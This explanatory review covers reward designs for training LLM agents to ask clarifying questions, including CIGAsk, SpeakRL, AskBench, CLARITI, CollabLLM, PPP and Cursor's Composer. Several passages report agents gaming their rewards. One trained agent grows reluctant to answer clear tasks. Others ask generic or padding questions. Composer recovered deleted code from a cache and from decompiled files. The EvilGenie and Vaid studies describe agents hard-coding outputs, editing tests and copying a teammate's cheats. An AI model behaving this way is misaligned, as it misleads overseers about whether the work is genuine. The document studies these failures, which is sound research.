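When Li and colleagues used the current agent for scoring instead of a frozen model, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the agent asked about 23.3% of ambiguous questions instead of 87.3%. Its average reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.53 during training, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 with the frozen model.

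### Measuring belief about the user's goal

CIGAsk's tests all involve answering questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (ICML 2026) applied a similar reward to τ-bench's customer-service tasks. After each tool call, a clarifier model with 1.7 billion parameters, separate from the agent, reads the conversation and decides whether to ask the customer a question.

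A tool-using task has no short answer to predict, so the reward measures how much a question and its reply improve the clarifier's prediction of a written summary of the customer's goal. It is the average log-probability of each token in the summary after the question and reply, minus the average before them. If the clarifier doesn't ask a question, the reward is 0.

In one example, a customer called Olivia Lopez wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. When the clarifier asked how she wanted to pay, the average rose from −3.26 to −2.62, so the question received a reward of 0.65. When it asked her to confirm that she still wanted the grey leather sneakers, the average fell slightly, and the question received a reward of −0.05.

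Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier only on shop tasks. The table shows average results for five agents, whose customers started with vague requests.

| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 23.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, 8B | 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained, 1.7B | 24.2% | 29.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |

The trained clarifier raised average success by 3.7 percentage points and added only 0.3 steps per task, because its questions saved some other steps. The gain is modest. On the 50 airline tasks, the 5.4-point increase amounts to fewer than three extra successes per agent. The effect on length also varied widely between agents. Conversations became 4.5 steps shorter with one agent and 4.2 steps longer with another.

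The clarifier asks questions only after a tool call, which is sometimes too late. One customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", and it wasn't clear whether the limit covered just the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked, but the agent had already bought the upgrade.

Unlike CIGAsk, Deng and colleagues' method lets the model being trained score its own questions, and the reward rose steadily. This may be because the clarifier only has to ask questions, not answer the user, so training changes its predictions less. During training, its predictions with the reply improved, while those without it stayed about as good.

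Both methods require the designer to know the right answer or goal. Kong and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much a reply changes what the agent does next. If the agent books flight AL208 after the customer's reply, they compare the probability of that booking given the reply with its probability given a placeholder reading "No information found". Their method gives this score the most weight when every attempt in a GRPO group earns the same final reward, because GRPO alone then provides no training signal. The method did 14 to 16% better than other GRPO-based methods. But a reply that the agent misunderstands can change its next action just as much as one it understands, so the method still needs the final reward to correct the score.

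### SpeakRL: a judge's opinion of the question

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, reward the question without looking at the reply. Their agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reads an unfinished conversation about a hotel, restaurant or train booking, and writes its reasoning followed by a question. The reward has two parts:

- up to 1 point for putting the reasoning and the question between the right markers
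- a rating from a judge model, which considers whether the question is relevant, clear, specific, connected to the conversation and useful for the task

Although the agent gets no reward for completing the booking, its success rate in whole conversations rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. The paper's abstract gives a slightly smaller gain of 20.14 points. Conversations also shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

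Reinforcement learning may not have been essential. A version trained instead on pairs of conversations, one with a clarifying question and one without, reached 45.7%, which is within the margin of error. The test also closely resembled the training, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, judged the questions and played the user in the test, and all the tasks came from one collection.

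Deng and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they used a judge's rating as the reward for their clarifier. With one of their agents, the success rate on new shop tasks was 18.3%, the same as with information gain. On the unfamiliar airline tasks, it was 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for information gain and 14.3% with no clarifier. Acikgoz and colleagues didn't test SpeakRL on a different kind of task, so it might have the same weakness.

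### AskBench: a list of missing facts

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, check each question the agent asks against a list of missing facts. They start with a complete exam question, such as one about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain. A language model rewrites it as "A patient presents with chest pain" and lists the facts it removed. A judge model marks which of these facts the agent asks about, and also plays the user.

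| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Before the last turn: gives a final answer | −2 |
| Before the last turn: asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last turn: asks about some of the listed facts | 0.8 |
| Before the last turn: asks about all of them | 1 |
| Last turn: answers correctly | 1 |
| Last turn: answers wrongly | −1 |
| Last turn: is still asking | −2 |

The 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on AskBench's incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers it gave only after learning every missing fact rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. Prompting the original model to ask a batch of questions before answering raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

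Better questions may not explain the whole improvement. On complete medical exam questions, where there was nothing to ask, training also raised the agent's accuracy from 65.3% to 93.6%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 91.8%.

Training made the agent less willing to answer directly. On another test, it asked questions on 94.1% of vague tasks, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of clear tasks without asking, down from 100%. The clear-task percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight such tasks. The agent's reluctance to answer directly is a natural result of the reward, since every training question had something missing and an early answer always lost 2 points.

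Zhao and colleagues trained a second agent to challenge false claims in users' questions. In 89.4% of cases, it corrected every false claim before answering, up from 18.8%. But in 46.3% of cases, it also asked a needless question after it had dealt with all the false claims.

### CLARITI: facts that matter and facts the user knows

Someone who reports a software bug can leave out dozens of facts. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) argue in *Asking What Matters* that a question is worth asking if the missing fact affects the result and the user can supply it. They trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes a set of questions before a separate coding agent starts work.

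To find out which facts matter, the researchers took real bug reports, removed different kinds of information and had the coding agent attempt 700 of the resulting vague reports. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the complete reports. A statistical model then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure had the largest estimated share (0.34), followed by details of how to fix it (0.18). The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain.

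A judge model counted a question as answerable by the user if the complete report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number.

The reward is the average of four scores, each of which blocks a way of raising the others:

| Score | What it measures | Example of a question that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
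| Non-redundancy | Share of questions that the vague report doesn't already answer | Asking for the exit code when the report gives it |
| Diversity | Share of questions unlike those asked about this or other reports | Asking for software versions every time |
| Answerability | Share of questions that the complete report answers | Asking in what order the program runs its internal components |
| Relevance | Average importance of the facts requested | Asking for an external link when the error message is missing |

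A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two scores gets no reward. Without the first score, the model could ask questions about facts already in the report, since these are always answerable.

The table shows how many of 250 vague reports the coding agent resolved after GPT-5, playing the user, had answered the questions.

| Source of questions | Resolved | Questions per report |
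|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI's model, imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed, complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its lead of 1.2 points amounts to only three reports. It asked for descriptions of the failure in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. When a report described unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting program that few users would know.

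Removing the answerability score almost eliminated the benefit of asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions hurt the coding agent by filling its input with useless text. However, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. The smaller GPT-5 nano had a similar share, 33.9%, and its questions still raised the success rate to 29.6%. Something other than answerability probably contributed to the loss of benefit.

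### Uncertainty about a tool call

In a tool call, the agent can often count the possibilities instead of estimating them with a language model. *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE-Agent, which lists the calls a request might mean and marks the missing values. If a missing value has n possible settings, the agent's certainty about it is 1/n.

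With two Friday flights, the certainty is 0.5. A question that settles the choice raises it to 1, so the question is worth 0.5. The agent subtracts 0.5 for each earlier question about the same detail, so a second question about the flight is worth nothing. On ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o got 59.7% of tool calls completely right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The next best method got 55.7% right and asked 2.56 questions per task.

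Suri and colleagues also used certainty in training, multiplying the usual reward by the certainty if the agent made a tool call and by 1 minus the certainty if it asked a question. With ten possible flights, a call gets a tenth of the usual reward and a question gets nine tenths.

They tested this on When2Call, where a model has to choose between calling a tool, asking, answering directly and declining. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 55.0% with the usual reward and to 65.2% with the weighted one. These figures come from the best of three training runs, on a test where the model writes its response freely. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the four options, the weighted reward raised accuracy only from 34.5% to 35.9%.

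### Obvious and vague questions

An agent can exploit a reward for asking questions by choosing ones that easily score well. Deng and colleagues saw this in their first experiments, where the simulated customer was so cooperative that it treated "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to reveal the next part of its goal. The clarifier soon asked little else. Each reply contained new information, so the reward was high, but the habit didn't carry over to tasks that needed precise questions.

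They solved this by training with a stricter simulated customer, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." CIGAsk's simulated user follows a similar rule. Training this way may lead to the opposite mistake, where the agent asks too few such questions, since many real people would respond to "Anything else?" with something useful.

Another weakness of CIGAsk is that, on an ambiguous question, the agent gets the 0.3 for asking anything at all, even something it already knows. The question score discourages this only if another attempt in the group contains a better question. An agent that asked just to collect the 0.3 would give poor answers afterwards, as the 3-billion-parameter model did without the question score.

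SpeakRL has the least protection. Its judge may give an obvious question a low rating, but the reward includes no penalty for asking when nothing is missing, and the agent needs a question to get full marks for format. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to long or repetitive questions. AskBench penalises questions about anything off the list, but as written, its reward pays again if the agent asks about the same fact twice. It also pays more for one long question that covers every fact than for a short one, however tiresome the long one is for the user. The certainty-weighted reward doesn't examine the wording at all, so "Could you tell me more?" earns as much as "Morning or evening?" (Composer, covered later, learned to ask questions to avoid a penalty.)

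CLARITI's first two scores directly address obvious and generic questions. In one case where GPT-5 nano asked only redundant questions and GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones, CLARITI asked none. But because its scores are all shares or averages, one excellent question scores as high as three, even if the coding agent needs the answers to all three.

### Leading questions

A leading question suggests its own answer, as in "You mean 2019, don't you?" The two information-gain rewards treat such questions differently because CIGAsk removes only the reply from the conversation, while Deng and colleagues also remove the question. The table uses invented probabilities for the tax example. In each row, the right answer has a probability of 0.2 before the question and 0.8 after the reply.

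| Question and reply | Probability after the question alone | CIGAsk's score | Score with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which year?" "2019." | 0.2 | ln 4 = 1.39 | 1.39 |
| "You mean 2019?" "Yes." | 0.5 | ln 1.6 = 0.47 | 1.39 |
| "You mean 2018?" "No, 2019." | 0.05 | ln 16 = 2.77, limited to 2 | 1.39 |

Under CIGAsk, a correct leading question earns less than an open one because its wording has already made the right answer more likely. But a wrong leading question earns the most, because it misleads the scoring model and so makes the user's correction look especially informative. Li and colleagues don't report whether their agent learned to ask such questions. Removing both the question and the reply avoids the problem, but it gives the agent full credit for information already in its own question.

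The other rewards have no specific defence against leading questions. SpeakRL's judge could well give a high rating to "You'd like the evening flight, wouldn't you?" because it is relevant, clear and specific. AskBench and CLARITI check which fact a question asks about, but not whether it pushes the user towards an answer.

In training, a leading question does little damage because the simulated user has a precise goal and can correct a wrong guess. A real customer who hasn't decided between two flights, or who doesn't read the question carefully, may just say yes. None of these methods has been tested with real users, so their results don't show how often that would happen.

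## CollabLLM and PPP: rewards taken from a whole conversation with a simulated user

CIGAsk scores a question by what the user's next reply reveals. CollabLLM and PPP continue the conversation with a simulated user and score how it turns out, so the reward can include things that no single reply shows, such as whether the task succeeded and how much work the user had to do.

### Why raters prefer an answer to a question

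Developers often train chatbots on the judgments of people who compare two replies to the same message. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that this favours complete answers that assume too much. A rater who compares "You're on the morning flight" with "Morning or evening?" sees that only the first reply finishes the job, but doesn't see the booking that the question would have led to.

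Their remedy is to delay the judgment by one exchange. Several simulated users ask the same thing but mean different things. Each answers the clarifying question, gets a final answer and checks whether it is right. If two of three customers want the morning flight, booking it immediately satisfies two, while a good question can satisfy all three. The direct answer wins ties, so a question that doesn't help is never preferred. Models trained on these delayed judgments had F1 scores 4 to 5% higher than models trained on immediate ones.

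### The multiturn-aware reward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, look further ahead. They give the reply m at turn j the multiturn-aware reward

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R(h, m, f | g) ],

where h is the conversation up to the user's latest message, g is the user's goal, f is a possible continuation and E is the average over continuations. In other words, a reply is worth the average score of the conversations it leads to. The score of one conversation is

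R = success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement.

The success term measures how well the final document, program or answer matches a reference. The second term penalizes the amount of text the user reads and writes, and the engagement term is a judge model's rating from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides it immediately, but the function also removes punctuation and common words such as "the", which the user didn't request. Reply B is a question about what the user prefers. The table illustrates the reward calculation with invented figures and λ = 0.0005.

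| Reply | What happens next | Success | Tokens | Engagement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user objects, and the new version still fails | 0 | 1,600 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| A | The user objects, and the new version works | 1 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A | The user doesn't notice the fault | 0 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | The user answers, and the function works | 1 | 1,200 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| B | The user answers at length, and the function works | 1 | 1,400 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
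| B | The user answers unclearly, and the function fails | 0 | 1,400 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Reply A gets 0.1 and reply B gets 0.9. Without the look-ahead, both would score 0 for success, because A's function is wrong and B doesn't contain one. When Wu and colleagues scored the two real replies, a judge of immediate helpfulness rated A higher, but the multiturn-aware reward gave B a much higher score.

The simulation takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues sample three continuations of each candidate reply and stop each one after two more exchanges. Scoring one candidate therefore takes up to six messages from the simulated user, six from the assistant and three engagement ratings, and training compares at least two candidates at every turn.

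The two-exchange limit also affects which questions look useful. If a task takes three rounds of questions, the first round gets no reward for success, because the simulation ends before the assistant produces a solution. But Suh and colleagues point out that simulating more exchanges gives the simulated user's unrealistic replies more time to add up.

### Documents, code and mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user. In the writing task, the goal is a document like a particular published article, and success is measured by BLEU, which scores how much the word sequences in the two texts overlap. The other tasks are programming problems and difficult mathematics problems. The table shows results for the version trained with online direct preference optimization, in which the model generates new replies during training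 and is trained to make those with higher rewards more likely.

| Model | Documents: BLEU | Code: tests passed | Mathematics: correct | Documents: engagement | Mathematics: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 | 3,400 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 | 2,900 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 | 2,370 |

The paper's headline figure is a relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best alternative. The absolute gains in the table are between 1.8 and 4 points. In mathematics, the gain is eight more correct answers out of 200.

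Engagement rose much more, but it is also part of the training reward. The judge is instructed to give the top mark only to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, so a model can raise its engagement score directly by asking more. In the writing task, engagement rose by 0.30 over the prompted model, while BLEU on the same scale rose by 0.018. Engagement therefore accounts for most of the improvement in that task if the terms count equally, as in the formula.

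Engagement is also a crude guide to whether a question is useful. In an example from *Ask to Be Sure* (2026), a study of film recommendation, two replies to a request for a comedy got similar engagement scores (0.9 and 0.8), but one was more than twice as effective as the other at reducing uncertainty about which film the user wanted. CollabLLM's method still raised the share of simulated conversations that reached the right film, from 21.5% to 26.6% on one dataset and from 25.4% to 30.0% on another.

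The model trained on programming also asked for clarification more often on a new task, which was to read a story and answer questions about it. It did so for 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%. However, it answered fewer clear questions directly, 72.3% compared with 90.4%.

### CollabLLM with real writers

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and participants spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. Some participants found the prompted model repetitive, and some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

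The set-up probably favoured an assistant that asks questions. Before starting, participants wrote answers to at least six questions about their topic. They were then told to share these notes gradually rather than paste them all in at once, and to answer the assistant's questions. People who can paste in all their notes at the start have less need for an assistant that asks for the information.

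The 2026 writing study by Suh and colleagues, described earlier, followed much the same procedure but found no benefit from training with a role-playing model, the kind of simulated user CollabLLM uses. However, they used a smaller assistant and a reward based only on judges' ratings, so they didn't test CollabLLM itself.

Their other experiments suggest that a more powerful role-playing model wouldn't solve the problem. They used judge models to compare each trained assistant with the untrained one on a set of real users' requests.

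| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model, 14B | 55.4% |
| The same, starting from real users' first messages | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model with varied personalities, 14B | 61.3% |
| Newer role-playing model with varied personalities, 32B | 63.3% |
| Trained on real messages, 14B | 68.4% |
| Trained on real messages, 32B | 75.0% |

The choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics and programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

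### PPP: vague requests and fussy users

CollabLLM's engagement score applies the same standard to every user, even though people differ in whether they welcome questions. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes these preferences part of the task. PPP stands for productive, proactive and personalized, and the reward has one term for each.

PPP starts with precise tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports, and BrowseComp+, a set of difficult research questions. A language model makes each request vague, cutting the average bug report from 194 words to 11. One research question becomes a query about the colour of a missing person's shirt, without the details that identify the person. The agent can use its usual tools or ask a simulated user, who has the full request.

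Each simulated user has one of 20 preferences. Some want short questions, some only multiple-choice questions, and some none at all. Eight preferences appear only in the test, including questions in Italian and questions that contain a joke. The reward is the sum of three terms:

| Term | What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Completes the task | Up to 1 |
| Questions | Asks only questions that the full request answers | +0.05 |
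| Questions | Asks something the user can't answer | −0.1 each time |
| Questions | Asks something the user would have to investigate | −0.5 each time |
| Preferences | Fully respects the user's preference | +0.05 |
| Preferences | Violates it | A penalty that depends on the preference |

For example, the penalty is 0.1 for a long question to a user who wants short ones, 0.5 for an open-ended question to a user who wants multiple choice, and 1 for any question to a user who wants none.

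### What happens when only completion counts

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, with GPT-5-Nano as the simulated user. To save computing time, they had the agent name only the functions that need changing in the main SWE-bench test. "Easy for the user" is the share of sessions that took little effort from the user. "Preferences" is the share of sessions in which the agent respected the user's preference, counting only sessions with questions.

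| Training | SWE-bench: completion | SWE-bench: easy for the user | SWE-bench: preferences | BrowseComp+: completion | BrowseComp+: easy for the user | BrowseComp+: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Completion only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| PPP without the question term | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
| PPP without the preference term | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
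| PPP | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |

Rewarding only completion gave about the same completion scores as PPP, but the agent followed users' preferences less closely than it had before training. In a version trained without the preference term, compliance with a request to write questions in JSON, a structured data format, fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. The agent could already do this, but the reward did not encourage it to continue.

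When trained with the question term in its reward, the agent went from about 0.5 to 1.2 questions per session on SWE-bench, nearly all of them easy for the user to answer. An agent trained without the term asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or would have to investigate. After training, the PPP agent asked at least one question about every vague bug report but seldom asked about precise ones.

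The ease scores are somewhat biased towards asking questions. If the agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything, the session counts as high-effort, because the user has to find the mistake. An agent that asks one easy question first avoids this label even if its answer is just as wrong.

The training also carried over to complete repairs when the bug reports were vague, raising the success rate on 100 such reports from 29% to about 36%. On the original, precise reports, the success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

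### PPP with real programmers

The first version of the paper had no test with people. A revised version adds one with 33 programmers, who worked on 100 SWE-bench tasks with each of three agents.

| Agent | Overall rating | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original Seed-OSS-36B | 3.45 | 70% |
| PPP | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

Programmers rated the PPP agent close to GPT-5 even though the agent solved far fewer problems, which suggests that they valued how it worked with them. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and the programmers said the number of questions was about right in 79%.

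But the participants also reported more high-effort questions from the PPP agent than from the other two, although training had penalised such questions. The simulated user evidently rated the difficulty of questions differently from the participants. Some also said that the agent repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. The participants could see the full bug report and the correct repair, which may have made the agent's questions easier to answer than they would normally be.

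A smaller study also found that users notice when an agent is rewarded for completing tasks but not for how the user feels. In *CollabBench* (2026), 15 people worked with agents on simulated household tasks. Agents trained with and without a reward for the user's feelings both needed fewer steps than the untrained agent. Participants described the agent trained without that reward as efficient but cold, and rated it lower for trust and empathy.

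### When the terms conflict

PPP adds the three terms and limits the total to between 0 and 1. The next table applies this to a vague task with a single right answer and a user who wants no questions. It assumes the agent gets no question bonus for asking nothing.

| What the agent does | Completion | Questions | Preference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | +0.05 | 1.05, limited to 1 |
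| Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Asks an easy question and succeeds | 1 | +0.05 | −1 | 0.05 |
| Asks an easy question and fails | 0 | +0.05 | −1 | −0.95, limited to 0 |

This agent gets no more reward for asking and then succeeding than for guessing wrong, so it should never ask, however unsure it is. Never asking may suit a user who would rather correct a draft than answer questions, but it is a poor rule for booking flights.

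The opposite problem arises with users who want at least three questions. The agent loses a full point for each missing question, so the reward trains it to ask pointless ones to reach three. An agent that succeeds after two easy questions gets 0.05. If it adds a third that the user can't answer, it loses 0.1 for that question, but its total rises to 0.95.

The limits also remove some distinctions. A successful agent with no penalties already has the maximum, so the two bonuses add nothing. An agent that fails gets 0 whether it asked one high-effort question or five.

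### Choosing the weights

Sun and colleagues chose the bonuses and penalties by experiment. Without either, the agent asked 4.65 questions on average, and 51% of them were good. With penalties alone it asked 0.81, 90% of them good, and with both it asked 1.10, 93% of them good. These results support using both, but don't show that the penalty for a high-effort question should be 0.5 rather than 0.2. Wu and colleagues also chose CollabLLM's λ for practical reasons. They set it for documents at a fifth of its value for code and mathematics, because long documents would otherwise quickly reach the maximum penalty of 1.

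GRPO, which PPP uses, makes the weights harder to interpret because it compares only the total rewards. Suppose one of five attempts completes the task but ignores the user's preference, two respect the preference but fail the task, and two do neither. If completing the task and respecting the preference each earn 1, the first three attempts all total 1 and get the same advantage, +0.82. *GDPO* (2026) proposes standardising each reward separately before adding them. The attempt that completed the task then gets +1.18 and the two that respected the preference get +0.72, because completing the task was rarer in this group. GDPO then rescales these sums across the whole training batch. Standardising also removes the original size of each reward, so a designer who wants completion to count more has to apply the weights after standardising.

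Another option is to let the weights vary from one conversation to the next. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, include the prices in the assistant's instructions:

reward = accuracy − α · questions − β · words in the answer,

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. The assistant can guess, ask, or answer several interpretations at once. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worth asking at α = 2 but not at α = 20. A long answer that covers both Friday flights might suit someone reading on a large screen, while a driver listening to the assistant would probably prefer a short question.

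After training, a model with 9 billion parameters asked a question in 54.8% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 42.7% at a penalty of 2 and 18.3% at a penalty of 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties that were not used in training. Prompting alone was unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model given the same instructions, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 23.6% to 49.6%. Berant and colleagues leave open how to find the right penalty for a particular user, but suggest inferring it from the user's preferences or feedback.

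## Composer: a coding agent trained on tests and on its users' reactions

Composer is a coding agent made by Cursor, a company that sells a code editor of the same name. A programmer types a request such as "the export button crashes on large albums, please fix it". Composer can read and edit files, run commands, search the code or the web, and ask the programmer a question. It usually ends by changing some files, and the programmer can keep or undo the changes.

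CollabLLM and PPP learned from simulated users. Cursor both trains Composer in simulated sessions and turns real customers' reactions into a reward.

### Simulated coding sessions

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the simulated part. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code and then applied reinforcement learning. Each attempt at a task runs on its own virtual machine, with a codebase and much the same tools that customers' agents have. The reward depends on whether the final code is correct, how succinct it is and whether it follows good engineering practice. The correctness part is a completion reward, which a program can compute by running tests if the task comes with them.

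Composer makes several attempts at each task, and training compares their scores, as in GRPO. But like EchoSpec's developers, Cursor doesn't divide the score differences by the group's standard deviation, so the attempt with a needless question in the earlier example would get an advantage of −0.08 instead of −2. Cursor left out the division because it greatly magnified small differences in behaviour whenever every attempt was equally correct.

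Those small differences come from extra rewards for coding style and communication, and from penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor added some of these during training, after the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments and, at another point, used only the terminal tool. Cursor doesn't explain why the model wrote the comments, but they may have reduced the length penalty, which weights thinking tokens and tool-call tokens separately.

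That penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Cursor hasn't published their values. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The first three units of effort then cost 2, but going from 99 units to 102 costs only 0.3. An extra file search therefore matters on a one-line fix and hardly matters in a job that takes hundreds of tool calls. The fixed price per search that Tang and colleagues tried made no such allowance, and their agent stopped making searches it needed.

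Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, Cursor's private test, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The tasks come from Cursor's engineers, whose requests are short and vague. The median request has 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gain over Kimi K2.5, because the gain also includes the effect of the extra training on code.

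### Recovering deleted code

As the model improves, it solves most of its training tasks, and it learns little from tasks it always solves. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor made 25 times as many artificial tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way of making them, called feature deletion. An agent removes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests, leaving the rest functional. Composer then has to write the feature again, and the feature's tests determine its reward.

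Suppose the feature exports photo albums as PDF files. The tests check that the exported file has the right pages in the right order, so they can pass whether Composer worked out how to write such a file or found the old code somewhere.

In one task, Composer found a leftover cache from a program that checks Python code for errors. The cache contained notes on functions the program had examined, including one whose source code had been deleted. Composer worked out the cache's format and recovered the deleted function's signature, which gives its name and the kinds of data it takes and returns. In another task, Composer translated compiled Java files back into readable code to reconstruct the interface of an outside library.

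Cursor counts these cases as reward hacking because the tasks were supposed to teach the model to write features, and most customers who ask for a new feature don't have a compiled copy of it. A programmer who had lost some source code might do the same and be praised for it. Cursor found the cases with monitoring tools that are themselves agents. It doesn't say how often they occurred or how it changed the tasks.

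Agents can also pass tests in cruder ways, such as writing the expected outputs straight into the program or editing the test files. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks in which both were easy to do. A language model that judged the attempts was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and extra tests that the agent couldn't see added very little.

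How the developer describes the job also matters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six leading models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated, about the same as in the first round.

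### A hint for one bad call

A Composer rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When a rollout gets too long, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of good calls, the mistake barely affects the reward.

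For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a correction at the point where the mistake happened. It inserts a short hint into the model's context just before the bad tool call, such as a reminder that lists the available tools. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with the hint, for that turn only.

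As an invented example, suppose the model gives the missing tool a probability of 0.6 and the right tool 0.2. With the hint in its context, those probabilities become 0.05 and 0.8. Training should move the model closer to the second pair even without the hint. StateAlign also gets its token scores by showing a model the same words in two contexts, but it uses the scores as rewards.

Because the hint adds nothing to the reward, Composer can't earn more reward by making extra tool calls. Ma and colleagues' agent did so when they rewarded well-worded searches. The method still requires finding the bad turn and writing a good hint, and Cursor doesn't explain how it does this at scale. Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool calls, but published no comparison of the model with and without it.

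### Learning from customers

"It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it," write Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The comparison of simulated customers with 451 real people on τ-bench supports them. Their alternative is to let customers use the current version of Composer and train on what happens:

1. The editor records how customers respond to the agent's work.
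2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become much worse at something.
5. If it passes, customers start using it, and the cycle begins again.

One cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because the rewards reflect the behavior of the model version that did the work. Training on last month's sessions would correct mistakes the model no longer makes, and could keep strengthening a habit after it had stopped helping.

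The resulting reward is a satisfaction reward, though nobody is asked for a rating. (GPT-4o's thumbs-up signal, covered in the next section, was more direct.) Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, by giving them to different customers:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
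| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The changes in the first two rows are small and hard to see in individual sessions. A customer may undo a good edit because the plan changed, or keep a bad one because they didn't check it carefully. Suppose customers normally keep 70% of edits (an invented figure) and a better version raises this by 2.28%, to 71.6%. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 6,500 edits from each version. Training is harder than this comparison because it also requires working out which of the model's many habits made the difference. Jackson and colleagues report that they need large batches of data to make any progress.

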